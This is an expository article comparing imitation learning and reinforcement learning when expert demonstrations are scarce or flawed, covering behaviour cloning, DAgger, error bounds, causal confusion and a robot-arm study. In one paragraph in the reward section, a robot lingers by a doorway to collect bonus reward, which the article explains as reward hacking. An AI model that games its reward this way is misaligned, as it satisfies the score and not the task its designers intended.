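# Imitation learning or reinforcement learning when expert data are scarce or unreliable

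## Learning from examples and learning from reward

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning are two ways of training a system that makes one decision after another, such as a robot arm, a self-driving car, or a program that suggests drug doses or answers questions. In imitation learning the system copies an expert, while in reinforcement learning (RL) it tries actions and shifts towards the ones that earn a higher score. The expert is usually a person, but Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) point out in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* that it can also be an algorithm too slow to run in real time, in which case the copy is useful simply because it is fast.

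*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) lists ALVINN, a late-1980s project at Carnegie Mellon University, among the earliest successes of imitation learning. ALVINN's neural network, which had a single hidden layer of five units, learned to steer a vehicle from camera images. Imitation learning and reinforcement learning are also often used together. The paper describes how the builders of AlphaGo, the program that beat a human Go master, first trained it on human games and then had it improve by trial and error.

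Imitation learning is the obvious choice when good examples are plentiful, but much less so when examples are few or the expert makes mistakes. The choice then depends on whether a reward can make up for what the examples lack.

### A robot, a room and a doorway

Suppose a robot must cross an open room and leave through a narrow doorway. Its *situation* (called the *state* in textbooks) at each moment is its position in the room. In each situation it takes an *action*, which is a step forward, back, left or right. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every situation. It is usually written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$.

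Suppose the robot must get out within twenty decisions. This limit is the *horizon*, $H$. The *reward* is a number given at each step, 1 for the step that takes the robot through the doorway and 0 for every other step. The *total reward* is the sum over the run, so it is 1 if the robot escapes in time and 0 otherwise. Many textbooks also multiply later rewards by a discount factor a little below 1, so that earlier rewards count for more. Murphy (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that the factor can stay at 1 when the horizon is fixed and known, and the formulas below leave it out.

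A *demonstration* is one recorded run by the expert. It lists the situations the expert passed through and the action the expert took in each, but no rewards.

In the middle of the room, almost any step towards the far wall will do and a poor one delays the robot only a moment, but at the doorway a single sideways step jams it against the frame and ends the run. In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) call situations like the doorway, where the policy has to take the same action as the expert, "critical". An expert's records can easily contain thousands of steps across open floor and only a handful at the door.

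### Two objectives

The simplest form of imitation learning is *behaviour cloning*. It treats the demonstrations as a set of questions with known answers: here is the situation, predict what the expert did. If $D$ is the set of recorded pairs of situation and action, cloning looks for the policy that makes the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{(s,a) \in D} \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

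This is the *log-likelihood* of the expert's actions. It contains no reward term, and cloning needs only a set of situations, each paired with the expert's action.

Suppose ten demonstrations reach the spot just before the doorway. In nine of them the expert steps forward, and in one the expert slips and steps left into the frame. The probabilities that maximise the likelihood are the observed frequencies, 0.9 for forward and 0.1 for left. A perfectly fitted clone therefore gets stuck in the doorway one time in ten, because the formula doesn't distinguish the slip from an intended step.

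RL has a different objective:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[ \sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t, a_t) \right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ stands for the average over runs that the policy itself produces, and $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward at decision $t$. The formula uses only these runs and their rewards, so it needs no expert demonstrations of crossing the room. At the spot before the doorway, if the policy chooses between the same two steps and goes forward with probability $p$, its expected total reward is $p$. This is highest at $p = 1$, so RL removes the slip that cloning reproduces.

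Learning from reward, however, takes many trials. An untrained robot that wanders at random may use up its twenty decisions without finding the doorway, and its total reward is then 0 however sensibly it began. Murphy calls this problem *sparse reward*. Nearly every action earns no reward, so the robot learns nothing from most trials. Even when a trial succeeds, the reward doesn't show which of the earlier steps contributed to the success.

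The two objectives are closer relatives than they look. To improve a policy step by step, a training program computes a gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's internal numbers. For cloning, the gradient is

$$\sum_{(s,a) \in D} \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

which pushes up the probability of every action the expert took. For RL, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, derive

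$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[ R \sum_{t=1}^{H} \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

where $R$ is the total reward of the run. The core term is the same. But the runs are now the policy's own, and the reward of each run sets how hard the push is. Cloning amounts to giving every action of the expert full marks. When the expert deserves full marks, that is a very efficient assumption, and with a worse expert it becomes a costly one.

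It also matters whose runs the policy learns from. Cloning trains the policy on situations the expert reached, but the robot has to act in situations it reaches itself. One small error can take it somewhere no demonstration covers, where it makes more errors.

### Feedback, trials and aims

Designers can make three choices separately: whether a system learns from fixed recordings or by trial, whether it learns from a person's example or a hand-written score, and whether it aims to equal that person or do better. People often talk as if imitation meant the first option in each case and RL meant the second.

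Training methods differ in where the feedback comes from. It can be examples of what to do, a reward that an engineer writes by hand, or a *learned reward*, which is a scoring function fitted to people's demonstrations or judgements. Methods also differ in whether the policy acts during training. In *offline* learning, the policy learns only from a fixed set of records. In *online* learning, it acts and receives new feedback on the results. Finally, a method may aim to match the expert or to surpass them.

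| Method | Feedback | Does the policy act during training? | Usual aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | The expert's recorded actions | No | Match the expert |
| Interactive imitation | The expert's advice on situations the policy has reached | Yes | Match the expert |
| Inverse RL | A reward fitted to demonstrations | Usually | Match the expert, sometimes surpass them |
| Offline RL | Rewards in fixed records | No | Surpass whoever produced the records |
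| Online RL | Rewards from new trials | Yes | The highest reward, with or without an expert |

*Interactive imitation* uses trials but no reward. Its best-known algorithm is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The current policy runs, the expert gives the right action for each situation it reached, and the trainer adds these answers to the data and refits the policy. If the robot tends to drift to the left of the doorway, the expert soon provides examples of how to recover from there. The expert has to stay available to label new situations, which is difficult when experts are scarce.

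*Offline RL* is the reverse case, with reward but no trials. Murphy distinguishes it from cloning, which assumes that an expert made the records. Offline RL can use records of poor behaviour, because the rewards show which parts went well. Its weakness is that the robot cannot try actions missing from the records to learn what would happen. *Inverse RL* infers a reward that would explain the demonstrations and then trains a policy on it.

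Imitation learning and reinforcement learning overlap. Gammelli and colleagues describe a method that ranks demonstrations by total reward and clones only the best few per cent. The method uses behaviour cloning but needs a reward, and it can outperform the average demonstrator.

Whether matching the expert is enough depends on how good the expert is. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis stress that imitation is not designed to outdo the expert. This follows from the likelihood formula, which reaches its maximum when the policy behaves as the expert did. Osa and colleagues offer a human parallel in ski jumping. The V-style, with the skis spread apart in the air, took decades to gain recognition, but it quickly became standard after some athletes succeeded with it in the 1990s and others copied them. Copying could spread the technique only after someone had jumped in a way that no existing expert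 did.

### Scarce data and unreliable data

Expert data can fall short by being scarce or by being unreliable, and the remedies differ.

Data are *scarce* when there are few demonstrations overall or few of a particular situation. The second kind of shortage is easier to miss. If experts walked straight up to the door in all of a thousand recorded crossings, none of the recordings shows what to do when pressed against the wall beside it. Osa and colleagues consider such gaps normal in imitation learning, because collecting demonstrations of every situation would take too much time and money.

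Data are *unreliable* when the recorded actions are poor guides to what the policy should do. The expert may slip, as in one of the ten runs at the doorway. Kumar and colleagues note that human experts often fail to act optimally at every step, even when the run succeeds. The records may also mix novices with veterans, or include experts who each act well but in different ways. Suppose a pillar stands in the room, and one expert always passes it on the left and another on the right. If the policy outputs a single steering angle and is trained to minimise squared error, the best fit is the average of the two experts' angles, which steers straight into the pillar.

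Demonstrations can be unreliable even when the expert makes no mistake. Osa and colleagues imagine a person who walks around an obstacle that the robot's sensors don't detect. The robot learns the detour but not the reason for it, so it keeps taking the detour after the obstacle is gone.

More demonstrations solve the problem of scarcity if they include the missing situations, but they do not solve unreliability if they come from the same source. With a thousand more runs from the expert who slips one time in ten, the clone's estimate of the slip rate becomes more precise but stays at about 10%. Kumar and colleagues state this more generally for tasks, like the doorway, where the total reward of a run cannot exceed 1. Their upper bound on how far a clone falls short of the best policy has two parts. The first is proportional to the number of distinct situations divided by the number of recorded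 decisions, so it shrinks towards zero as records accumulate. The second reflects how poorly the records cover what the best policy would do, and adding records does not reduce it.

Expert data are often both scarce and unreliable, and fixing one problem can worsen the other. A team with too few expert recordings will be tempted to accept recordings from less skilled people, but throwing out every doubtful recording may leave it with too few.

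### What a reward is worth

This suggests that a reward signal is more useful when expert data are scarcer or worse. With thousands of clean demonstrations of going through the doorway, the robot would learn little from a reward that it couldn't learn by copying. If there are only three demonstrations and one is botched, a cloned policy has almost nothing to learn from. The reward for getting through the door is still as informative as before, because it doesn't depend on the expert's skill or on there being an expert.

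The rule is plausible, but it rests on three premises, and any of them can fail.

The first is that someone can supply a good reward. Go and the old Atari video games come with an unambiguous score. Osa and colleagues contrast them with driving a car and tying a knot, which people can easily demonstrate but can hardly put into a formula. Murphy observes that imitation is often used where demonstrations exist and a good reward is hard to design. So teams with poor demonstrations would gain most from a reward, but they may well have turned to demonstrations because they couldn't specify a good reward.

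RL also requires trials that are practical to run. Gammelli and colleagues suggest that RL may be the better method when samples are easy to collect, for instance when a good simulator exists, and they warn that exploration can be costly or unsafe for a robot that works close to people. A robot can bump into a door frame ten thousand times in simulation without harming anyone, but the same policy learning on a hospital ward could injure people. Recorded rewards can partly replace new trials, but only within the limits of what was recorded.

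Finally, the reward has to stay accurate under optimisation, which is a stricter requirement than being accurate at the start. If the robot keeps failing to find the doorway, an engineer might add a bonus of 0.1 for every step that ends within a metre of it. Suppose the door is ten steps away, and steps eight and nine end inside that metre. An expert who walks straight through scores 0.2 in bonuses plus 1 for the exit, or 1.2. A robot that walks up to the door, stays within a metre of it until its last decision and then leaves collects twelve bonuses and scores 2.2. RL will find the second policy if it searches well enough, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Checking the new reward against recordings of the expert would not have revealed the problem, because the expert never lingered at the door.

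## Too few demonstrations

Gaps in the demonstrations matter even for a policy that copies the expert almost perfectly. If a robot trained to copy the expert steps slightly too far left on its way to a doorway, it has fewer examples to go by, so its next step is more likely to be wrong too. A few steps later it is beside the door frame, where it has no examples to follow.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, traced these *compounding errors* to ordinary supervised learning's assumption that training and test examples come from the same source. The assumption is reasonable for a program that labels photographs, because its answer to one photograph has no effect on the next, but a policy's action affects the situation it meets next. Researchers call the resulting mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets *distribution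 shift*.

More demonstrations of the same kind do little to prepare a clone for situations the expert never enters. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a clone to play Super Mario Bros. from the moves of a planning program that could simulate the game ahead of time. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The clone often got stuck against obstacles because no example showed a jump from that position. Its performance stagnated even when it was trained on more of the planner's games.

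### What one error in a thousand can cost

A short calculation bounds the harm such errors can do. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the clone picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert reaches, and assume that the expert always takes the same action in the same situation. Suppose the expert and the clone start the same run, with the same chance events. They are in identical situations until they first disagree, so the chance that they first disagree at a given decision is no higher than the clone's error rate at that decision. Adding these chances over $H$ decisions shows that the probability of any disagreement during the run is at most $H\varepsilon$.

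If the two never disagree, the clone earns exactly what the expert earns. If they do disagree, the clone loses at most $R$, which here stands for the range of total reward, from the worst possible run to the best. Writing $J$ for expected total reward, $\pi^*$ for the expert and $\hat{\pi}$ for the clone, this gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \le R \cdot H \cdot \varepsilon$$

In a task of 100 decisions, each worth up to one point, $H = 100$ and $R = 100$. If a clone errs in 0.1% of the expert's situations, the chance that it errs at least once in a run is at most 100 × 0.001, or 10%, and an error can lose up to 100 points. The clone may therefore lose an average of 10 points out of 100. If the task is twice as long, $H$ and $R$ both double and the possible average loss rises to 40 points out of 200. This is why people say the loss from copying errors grows with the square of the horizon.

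The bound is pessimistic because it treats every error as if it ruined the whole run. When points come in evenly, an error halfway through can only spoil the second half, which reduces the 10 points to about 5. The growth is still quadratic, and Ross and colleagues point to problems in which the loss does grow that way.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues addressed this problem with DAgger, an interactive method in which the expert labels situations that the learner has reached. The cycle of acting, labelling and refitting repeats many times. In the early rounds the expert can also make some of the decisions, so that a poor policy doesn't fill the data with situations that a better one will never reach.

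One test of DAgger used the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space and has no barriers. A human player supplied the steering labels. Ordinary behavioural cloning did not improve with more laps, because the player's laps were nearly all alike and never showed how to recover from a mistake. Each round of DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 labelled images, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off the track.

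The theory behind DAgger turns on how much a single mistake costs if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Call the largest such cost $\mu$. A task with a small $\mu$ is *recoverable*. To compare the learner with the expert, start from a run in which the expert makes all 100 decisions, then let the learner make the first one, then the first two, and so on until it makes them all. Each of these changes hands over one more decision. The learner gets that decision wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, and a wrong decision costs at most $\mu$, because the expert makes all the later ones. Adding up the $H$ changes gives

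$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \le \mu \cdot H \cdot \varepsilon$$

If one mistake lowers the score by at most 1 point, the learner in the example loses at most 1 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 points, compared with 10 under the earlier bound.

This improvement requires two things. First, the error rate now has to be 0.1% in the situations the *learner* reaches. A fixed set of expert recordings cannot guarantee that, but DAgger works towards it by collecting labels in those situations. Second, the learner must be able to recover from mistakes. At the doorway, one sideways step ends the run, so $\mu$ is as large as $R$ and the bound is no better than the one for cloning.

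Labeling is also hard work for people. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, object that DAgger keeps requesting labels for situations that neither the expert nor a good learner would enter. A driver who gives steering commands while the learner controls the car also reacts late and then overcorrects. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) adds that the system can start to oscillate when control switches rapidly between the policy and the person, which makes good corrections even harder. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the expert watches, takes over when the situation becomes unsafe, and hands control back afterwards.

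Spencer and colleagues also train the policy on the moments when the expert does not intervene, assuming that the policy was then doing well enough. In their driving task, the policy learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples, about one minute of expert control. Using a program as the expert removes the burden on people. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies DAgger to language-model agents, with a teacher policy as the expert.

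### Does a longer task need more demonstrations?

For years the quadratic bound was the standard argument for interactive methods. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it is a weaker argument than it looks. They analysed cloning with *logarithmic loss*, which is the log-likelihood objective from the previous section with its sign reversed. Let $n$ be the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner can choose from. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the clone's loss satisfies

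$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \le 8R \cdot \frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the horizon. With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, it is about 8.5% of $R$, whether a run has ten decisions or ten thousand.

In the classical argument, one estimates an error rate per decision and multiplies it by $H$. Foster and colleagues work with whole runs instead. The log-probabilities of the actions in a run add up to the log-probability of the run, apart from terms that the policy cannot influence. Minimising logarithmic loss therefore fits the expert's distribution over whole runs, and $n$ demonstrations are $n$ independent samples from it. The expert's run and the clone's coincide until their first disagreement, so the chance of a disagreement somewhere is the same whichever run one follows, and errors do not compound in the step from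 the expert's situations to the clone's.

The earlier arithmetic still holds, so a clone that errs independently once in a thousand decisions can lose 10 points in 100. But under the theorem, for a given number of demonstrations, the share of runs containing any error stays below the same limit however long the runs are. Foster and colleagues also prove that under their conditions no interactive method can do better in every case, even when mistakes are easy to recover from.

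Their experiments partly support this result. When they rescaled the rewards to keep the total fixed, the clone's shortfall did not grow with the horizon in Walker2d, a simulated walking figure, or in the Atari game BeamRider. It did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, which they attribute to the expert having to be more complicated for longer strings. In all of these tests the clone had the same network architecture as the expert, which guarantees the theorem's main condition, but few projects outside the laboratory can match the two architectures.

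#### When the conditions fail

The main condition is that the policies available to the learner include the expert's own policy, which theorists call *realizability*. This condition fails when the learner's network is too small, and presumably fails to some degree whenever the expert is a person. If even the best available policy errs at some rate $\varepsilon_0$, the guarantee for ordinary cloning again contains a term $R \cdot H \cdot \varepsilon_0$, which more demonstrations cannot remove. Foster and colleagues can remove the horizon from the guarantee only if the best available policy is close to the expert over whole runs, which is a stricter requirement.

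*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) deliberately broke this condition by shrinking the learner. In four simulated control tasks, the expert was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units each, and the learners had between 2 and 64 units per layer. Cloning received ten expert runs, and DAgger received ten rounds of labels. Both did well at full size and got worse as the network shrank. So the expert's advice on situations the learner itself reached was not enough when the learner could not represent the expert's behaviour.

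Their own method, OVI, kept working even with the smallest networks. It also queries the expert in situations the learner has reached, but it fits a *value function*, an estimate of the total reward that follows each action if the expert takes over afterwards. This function can be much simpler than the expert's behaviour. If passing a pillar on either side works equally well, both sides have the same value, and the learner can ignore the expert's habit of going left. Viano and colleagues also prove that, in general, a simple value function doesn't reduce the number of demonstrations needed when the learner has only recordings. In some tasks with only two decisions and two candidate value functions, that number still grows with the number of situations. On this evidence, the stronger reason for interaction in 2026 is that it lets a limited learner ignore details that don't matter, and the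 length of the task is now a secondary reason.

*Parameter sharing* means that one network makes all the decisions in a run. If each of the $H$ decisions has its own rule instead, $\log|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $H$. If every decision can also earn reward, the number of demonstrations needed again grows with $H^2$, and DAgger keeps its old advantage. Almost every practical system uses one network throughout, so this condition rarely fails.

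The total reward must also stay within a fixed range. If each extra decision can earn another point, $R$ grows with $H$ and so does the possible loss in points, although the loss doesn't grow as a share of the total.

The formula also holds only if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. When the expert's choices vary, the loss in general shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving the loss takes four times as many demonstrations. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) finds that interactive methods have a further advantage when the expert's answers are noisy.

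Robots pose a more basic difficulty because their actions are often continuous. A clone that outputs a steering angle will never match the expert's angle exactly, so it disagrees with the expert at practically every decision, and a bound on the chance of any disagreement is useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error of a smooth, deterministic clone can then grow exponentially with the horizon, even in a system that settles down by itself after a disturbance.

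In this construction, the learner faces one of two systems and has too little data to tell which. The corrections that stabilise one destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the expert. In a simulation of such a system, a controller that did nothing had smaller errors than every trained policy. The result applies to any method that learns from expert recordings alone, so switching from cloning to offline RL does not avoid the problem.

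One remedy is *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out before it observes again. More complex policies that sample from a range of possible actions also help, as do expert recordings that cover a wider set of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies chunking and deliberately varied data. The exponential case is a worst case, and it did not appear in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions. Still, robot builders have less reason than builders of language models to rely on the horizon-free result.

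### Twelve to two hundred demonstrations on a real arm

A laboratory cannot use these bounds to decide whether to record 20 demonstrations or 200. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, measured how the number of demonstrations affected performance on one task with a low-cost robot arm. The arm had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket within 30 seconds while two red balls lay nearby. One operator recorded the demonstrations by remote control. Cowling arranged them in sets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200, each larger set containing the smaller ones, and ran every trained policy on the same ten arrangements of the balls. The study comprises 1,340 scored attempts.

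All four policies use action chunking. ACT and Diffusion Policy were trained from scratch, except for a standard image encoder. The policies named SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ were first *pretrained* on recordings of other robots and tasks. The table gives successes out of attempts.

| Policy | Pretrained on robot data? | 12 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | No | 1/40 | 11/40 | 18/40 | 37/40 | 35/40 |
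| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Yes | 16/40 | 28/40 | 27/40 | 30/40 | 29/40 |
| SmolVLA | Yes | 2/40 | 4/40 | 21/40 | 14/40 | 15/40 |
| Diffusion Policy (idle start removed) | No | 0/20 | 6/20 | 25/50 | 6/30 | 12/30 |

With 12 demonstrations, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 40% of attempts and ACT in 3%. With 25, the gap was 43 percentage points. The recordings show that the advantage came from grasping the ball. After 12 demonstrations, $\pi_{0.5}$ got its gripper around the ball in 27 of 40 attempts, and ACT in 6 of 60. ACT moved every time but usually closed the gripper in the wrong place.

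Pretraining did not guarantee an advantage, however. SmolVLA was also pretrained but did no better than ACT on the smallest sets. Even $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in only 4 of 110 attempts when Cowling adapted it with a method that changes less than 0.1% of its weights. The figures in the table come from a version that retrained about a sixth of the weights. The advantage at 12 and 25 demonstrations was therefore found for only one model, adapted in one way.

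At 100 demonstrations the order reversed, with ACT succeeding in 37 of 40 attempts and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 30. The evidence for this reversal is weaker than for the early lead. If the two policies were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and the difference at 200 demonstrations is less certain still. Cowling also tested the policies on different days, with dimmer light for $\pi_{0.5}$. The data do show that $\pi_{0.5}$'s large lead at 25 demonstrations was no longer measurable at 100.

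The comparison is also confounded because each policy trained for the same number of steps whatever the size of its data set, so a larger set meant fewer passes over each recording. $\pi_{0.5}$ trained on each frame about 31 times with 12 demonstrations but only about twice with 200. Its success rate barely changed beyond 25 demonstrations, which could reflect a real ceiling or too little training. Cowling therefore does not claim that more data stopped helping, and plans to repeat the comparison with the number of passes held constant. The result for small data sets is more reliable because every policy trained on those data many times.

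### Copying the wrong cue

A small or uniform set of demonstrations can also leave it unclear *why* the expert acted. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light is on in nearly every recorded frame in which the driver is braking, so a clone can predict braking very accurately from the light alone. On the road, the light comes on only after the clone itself has braked, so when a pedestrian steps out, the light is off and the car drives on. A clone trained on the same images with the dashboard covered has to use the pedestrian as its cue, and it drives well.

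*Causal confusion* is the mistake of treating something that merely accompanies the expert's action as its cause. To test for it, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the inputs in several games and simulated control tasks. Clones given this extra input needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward, or never reached it. In Pong, the clone with the extra input predicted the expert's moves better in recordings it had not trained on, yet it played worse. Choosing a policy by its accuracy on held-back demonstrations, which is the usual check, can therefore select the worse one.

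In a simulated driving experiment, a policy that received the car's recent path as well as the current view predicted the expert better than a policy without that history, but it drove worse. It covered 145 units of distance, compared with 269 for the other policy, and needed more than twice as many interventions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem, because a policy that can infer its last action from past observations tends to repeat it. In the related inertia problem, a cloned policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped.

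Cowling's robot arm behaved much like that stopped car. Each demonstration began with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds, before the operator moved. At 30 frames per second, that is about 84 frames in which an image of a resting arm is paired with the action of staying at rest. The cameras did not record the operator's decision to start moving. If a policy learns to stay still, the next image is the same, so it stays still again.

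Diffusion Policy, trained on these recordings, never started moving in 106 of 110 attempts. After Cowling cut the pause from the same demonstrations and retrained the model, the arm failed to start in only 15 of 150. To rule out a change in the equipment as the cause of the improvement, he also retrained a model on the uncut recordings, and that model froze in 9 of 10 attempts. SmolVLA, which he trained only on the uncut recordings, froze in 94 of 200. It froze least often when trained on 50 demonstrations, where its score peaks, and this explains much of its odd curve in the table.

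ACT and $\pi_{0.5}$ learned from the same uncut recordings and never froze. Chunk length may be part of the reason. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA predict about 1.6 seconds of movement at a time, so at the start of a demonstration they had only stillness to predict. ACT predicts 3.3 seconds, which usually includes the moment the operator started moving. But $\pi_{0.5}$ also predicts only 50 steps, about as many as SmolVLA, so chunk length cannot be the whole explanation.

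Cutting the pause was easy once Cowling knew the cause. When nobody knows which cue is wrong, de Haan and colleagues train a network that can act with any subset of its inputs hidden, then look for the subset that works. They can ask the expert about the situations where hiding different inputs changes the network's action most. If a driver says "brake" for a pedestrian while the light is off, that shows the light is the wrong cue. This method needed far fewer questions than DAgger. Alternatively, they let the network act with different inputs hidden and compare the rewards. This requires no further help from the expert, and a handful of trials can be enough to identify the right inputs when the recordings can't.

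In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe causal confusion as a persistent hazard of imitation learning, though they note that some researchers blame distribution shift for the same failures. They encountered it while training a small module to correct a large robot model on site. The module learns the difference between what a human operator does when taking over and what the large model had planned to do. If the module receives the planned action as an input, it can learn to cancel that action out, and then has to learn the operator's whole behaviour from a few takeovers. Guo and colleagues prove that this shortcut is an exact solution of the training problem, so more data would not remove it. They therefore withheld the planned action from the module. With two hours of human data and no reward, the robot's success rate at plugging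 a connector into a socket rose from 10.0% to 53.3%.

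## Experts who make mistakes

The difficulties so far can arise even with a perfect expert, but experts often make mistakes too. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, give the example of a program that learns basketball from professional games. An average game contains 14.3 turnovers, and the footage has no labels marking them as mistakes to avoid.

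The harm from experts' errors depends more on their pattern than on their number. *Random slips* differ from one occasion to the next. If a nurse misreads a dial once in fifty readings, the correct action is still the most common one in the records. A *systematic error* recurs whenever the situation does. If everyone on a ward learned the same outdated dose, that dose appears in the records every time. When the demonstrators have *mixed skill*, the errors cluster by person, so it helps to know who made each recording.

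An expert can also act on *hidden information*. Suppose a doctor raises the dose for the one patient in ten who looks grey, but the records contain only laboratory values. The doctor is right, but the records would look the same if the doctor had raised the dose by mistake one time in ten. A policy that always takes the most common action removes such mistakes, but it also removes the doctor's well-founded exceptions. Counting actions cannot distinguish the two cases, so someone has to record what the doctor saw or check how the patients fared.

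### Random slips in a long task

Sriraman and colleagues, in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, analyse random slips. In their model the expert follows a good policy $\pi^*$ with probability $1-\eta$ at each decision, and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution $\nu$:

$$\pi^*_\eta(a \mid s) = (1-\eta)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \eta\,\nu(a \mid s)$$

The learner observes only the noisy expert $\pi^*_\eta$ but has to perform as well as the clean one, $\pi^*$. With $\eta = 0.05$ and $H = 100$, the chance that a demonstration contains no noise is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. A set of 1,000 demonstrations would include about six clean ones.

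The horizon-free guarantee of Foster and colleagues still holds here, but it now promises a good copy of the noisy expert. A learner that knows $\eta$ and $\nu$ can do better. It looks for the policy that would reproduce the records once the noise is added, and then acts without the noise. This works if there are enough data. Suppose that the clean expert and all the candidate policies always take the same action in the same situation. The learned policy $\hat{\pi}$ then satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

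$$D(\pi^*, \hat{\pi}) \le C\,(1+\eta)\,(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)} \cdot \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

$D$ is the squared Hellinger distance between the runs of the two policies. It is 0 if the policies produce the same runs equally often and 1 if they have no run in common. $C$ is a fixed constant, and $n$ and $|\Pi|$ are again the numbers of demonstrations and candidate policies. The loss in reward is at most a constant times $R \cdot D$.

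Without noise, the terms in $\eta$ equal 1 and the guarantee does not depend on the horizon. With 5% noise, the same guarantee requires $(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$ times as many demonstrations, a factor of about 187 for 100 decisions, 32,000 for 200 and 150 billion for 500. If the expert makes one mistake in a thousand decisions, the factor for 100 decisions is 1.1. The exponential growth starts to matter when the expert makes more than about one mistake per run.

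In the worst case, no method of learning from the recordings can avoid this growth. Sriraman and colleagues prove this with a task like a long corridor, where every wrong step drops the walker into a pit. Two candidate policies agree at every step except the last. The clean expert always reaches the last step, so one clean demonstration would show which candidate is right. The noisy expert reaches it with probability $0.95^{99}$, about 0.6%, and the other recordings end in the pit, where the candidates behave identically.

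This proof depends on the expert being unable to climb out of the pit after a slip. If the expert could climb out, the recordings would still show the later decisions, and would also show how to recover. The exponential result therefore applies more to tasks where mistakes are hard to undo, such as a long calculation, than to steering a car back into its lane.

#### Asking the noisy expert

Suppose the learner can walk the corridor itself and ask the noisy expert for advice at every step, as in DAgger. Each expert mistake then affects only one piece of advice and no longer determines where the run goes. Once the learner has worked out the early steps, it reaches the last one every time. The advice there is right at least 95% of the time, so a few visits are enough to distinguish the two candidates.

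In general, the number of rounds needed to bring $D$ down to a target $\varepsilon$ is at most proportional to

$$\frac{H^2 \log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2 (1-\eta)^2}$$

In each round, the learner performs the task once and receives advice on every decision. The square of the horizon is still a large factor, but doubling the length of the task only quadruples it, while the offline factor rises from 187 to 32,000.

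This result assumes that the learner knows the noise, which is unrealistic. Sriraman and colleagues drop that assumption for experts whose clean policy always takes the same action in the same situation. For these experts, the number of rounds doesn't depend on the horizon. The authors require that $\eta(1+\rho) < 1$, where $\rho$ is the largest probability that the noise gives to any one action. This is equivalent to $1-\eta > \eta\rho$, so the right action must be more common than any particular wrong one. An expert who makes the same mistake most of the time doesn't meet this condition, and asking again will usually produce the same mistake.

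#### On-policy distillation

Language models are a natural place to try this, because the expert can be another model. In *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text so far is the situation and the next token is the action. At each point in the student's text, a teacher model supplies its own probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, clones entire answers written by the teacher.

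Training can measure the gap between the teacher and student models in either direction. The *forward* version draws a token from the teacher and trains the student to predict it. The *reverse* version draws a token from the student and reinforces it if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does. The student usually also samples the tokens of its answer from its own probabilities. Sriraman and colleagues instead make it choose the most probable token each time, which is called *greedy* decoding. Random sampling adds the student's own errors to the text, and the teacher's predictions after an error may be worthless.

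They first tested this on a small model that adds 31 digits modulo 7 (keeping only the remainder after division by 7) and writes out every running total. At each total, the noisy teacher drew a random digit with probability 0.2. After its first error, everything it wrote was random. Only about 0.3% of its complete solutions were free of errors. Both greedy versions reached perfect accuracy. Cloning learned nothing from a million solutions, and on-policy distillation with random picks also learned nothing. With a clean teacher, cloning learned fastest, as Foster and colleagues' theory predicts.

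The noise in this test is deliberately close to the worst case, since one error ruins the rest of the solution. Cloning performed much better with shorter sums or less noise. In some settings it learned faster from slightly noisy solutions than from clean ones, perhaps because the errors included situations that a perfect teacher never enters.

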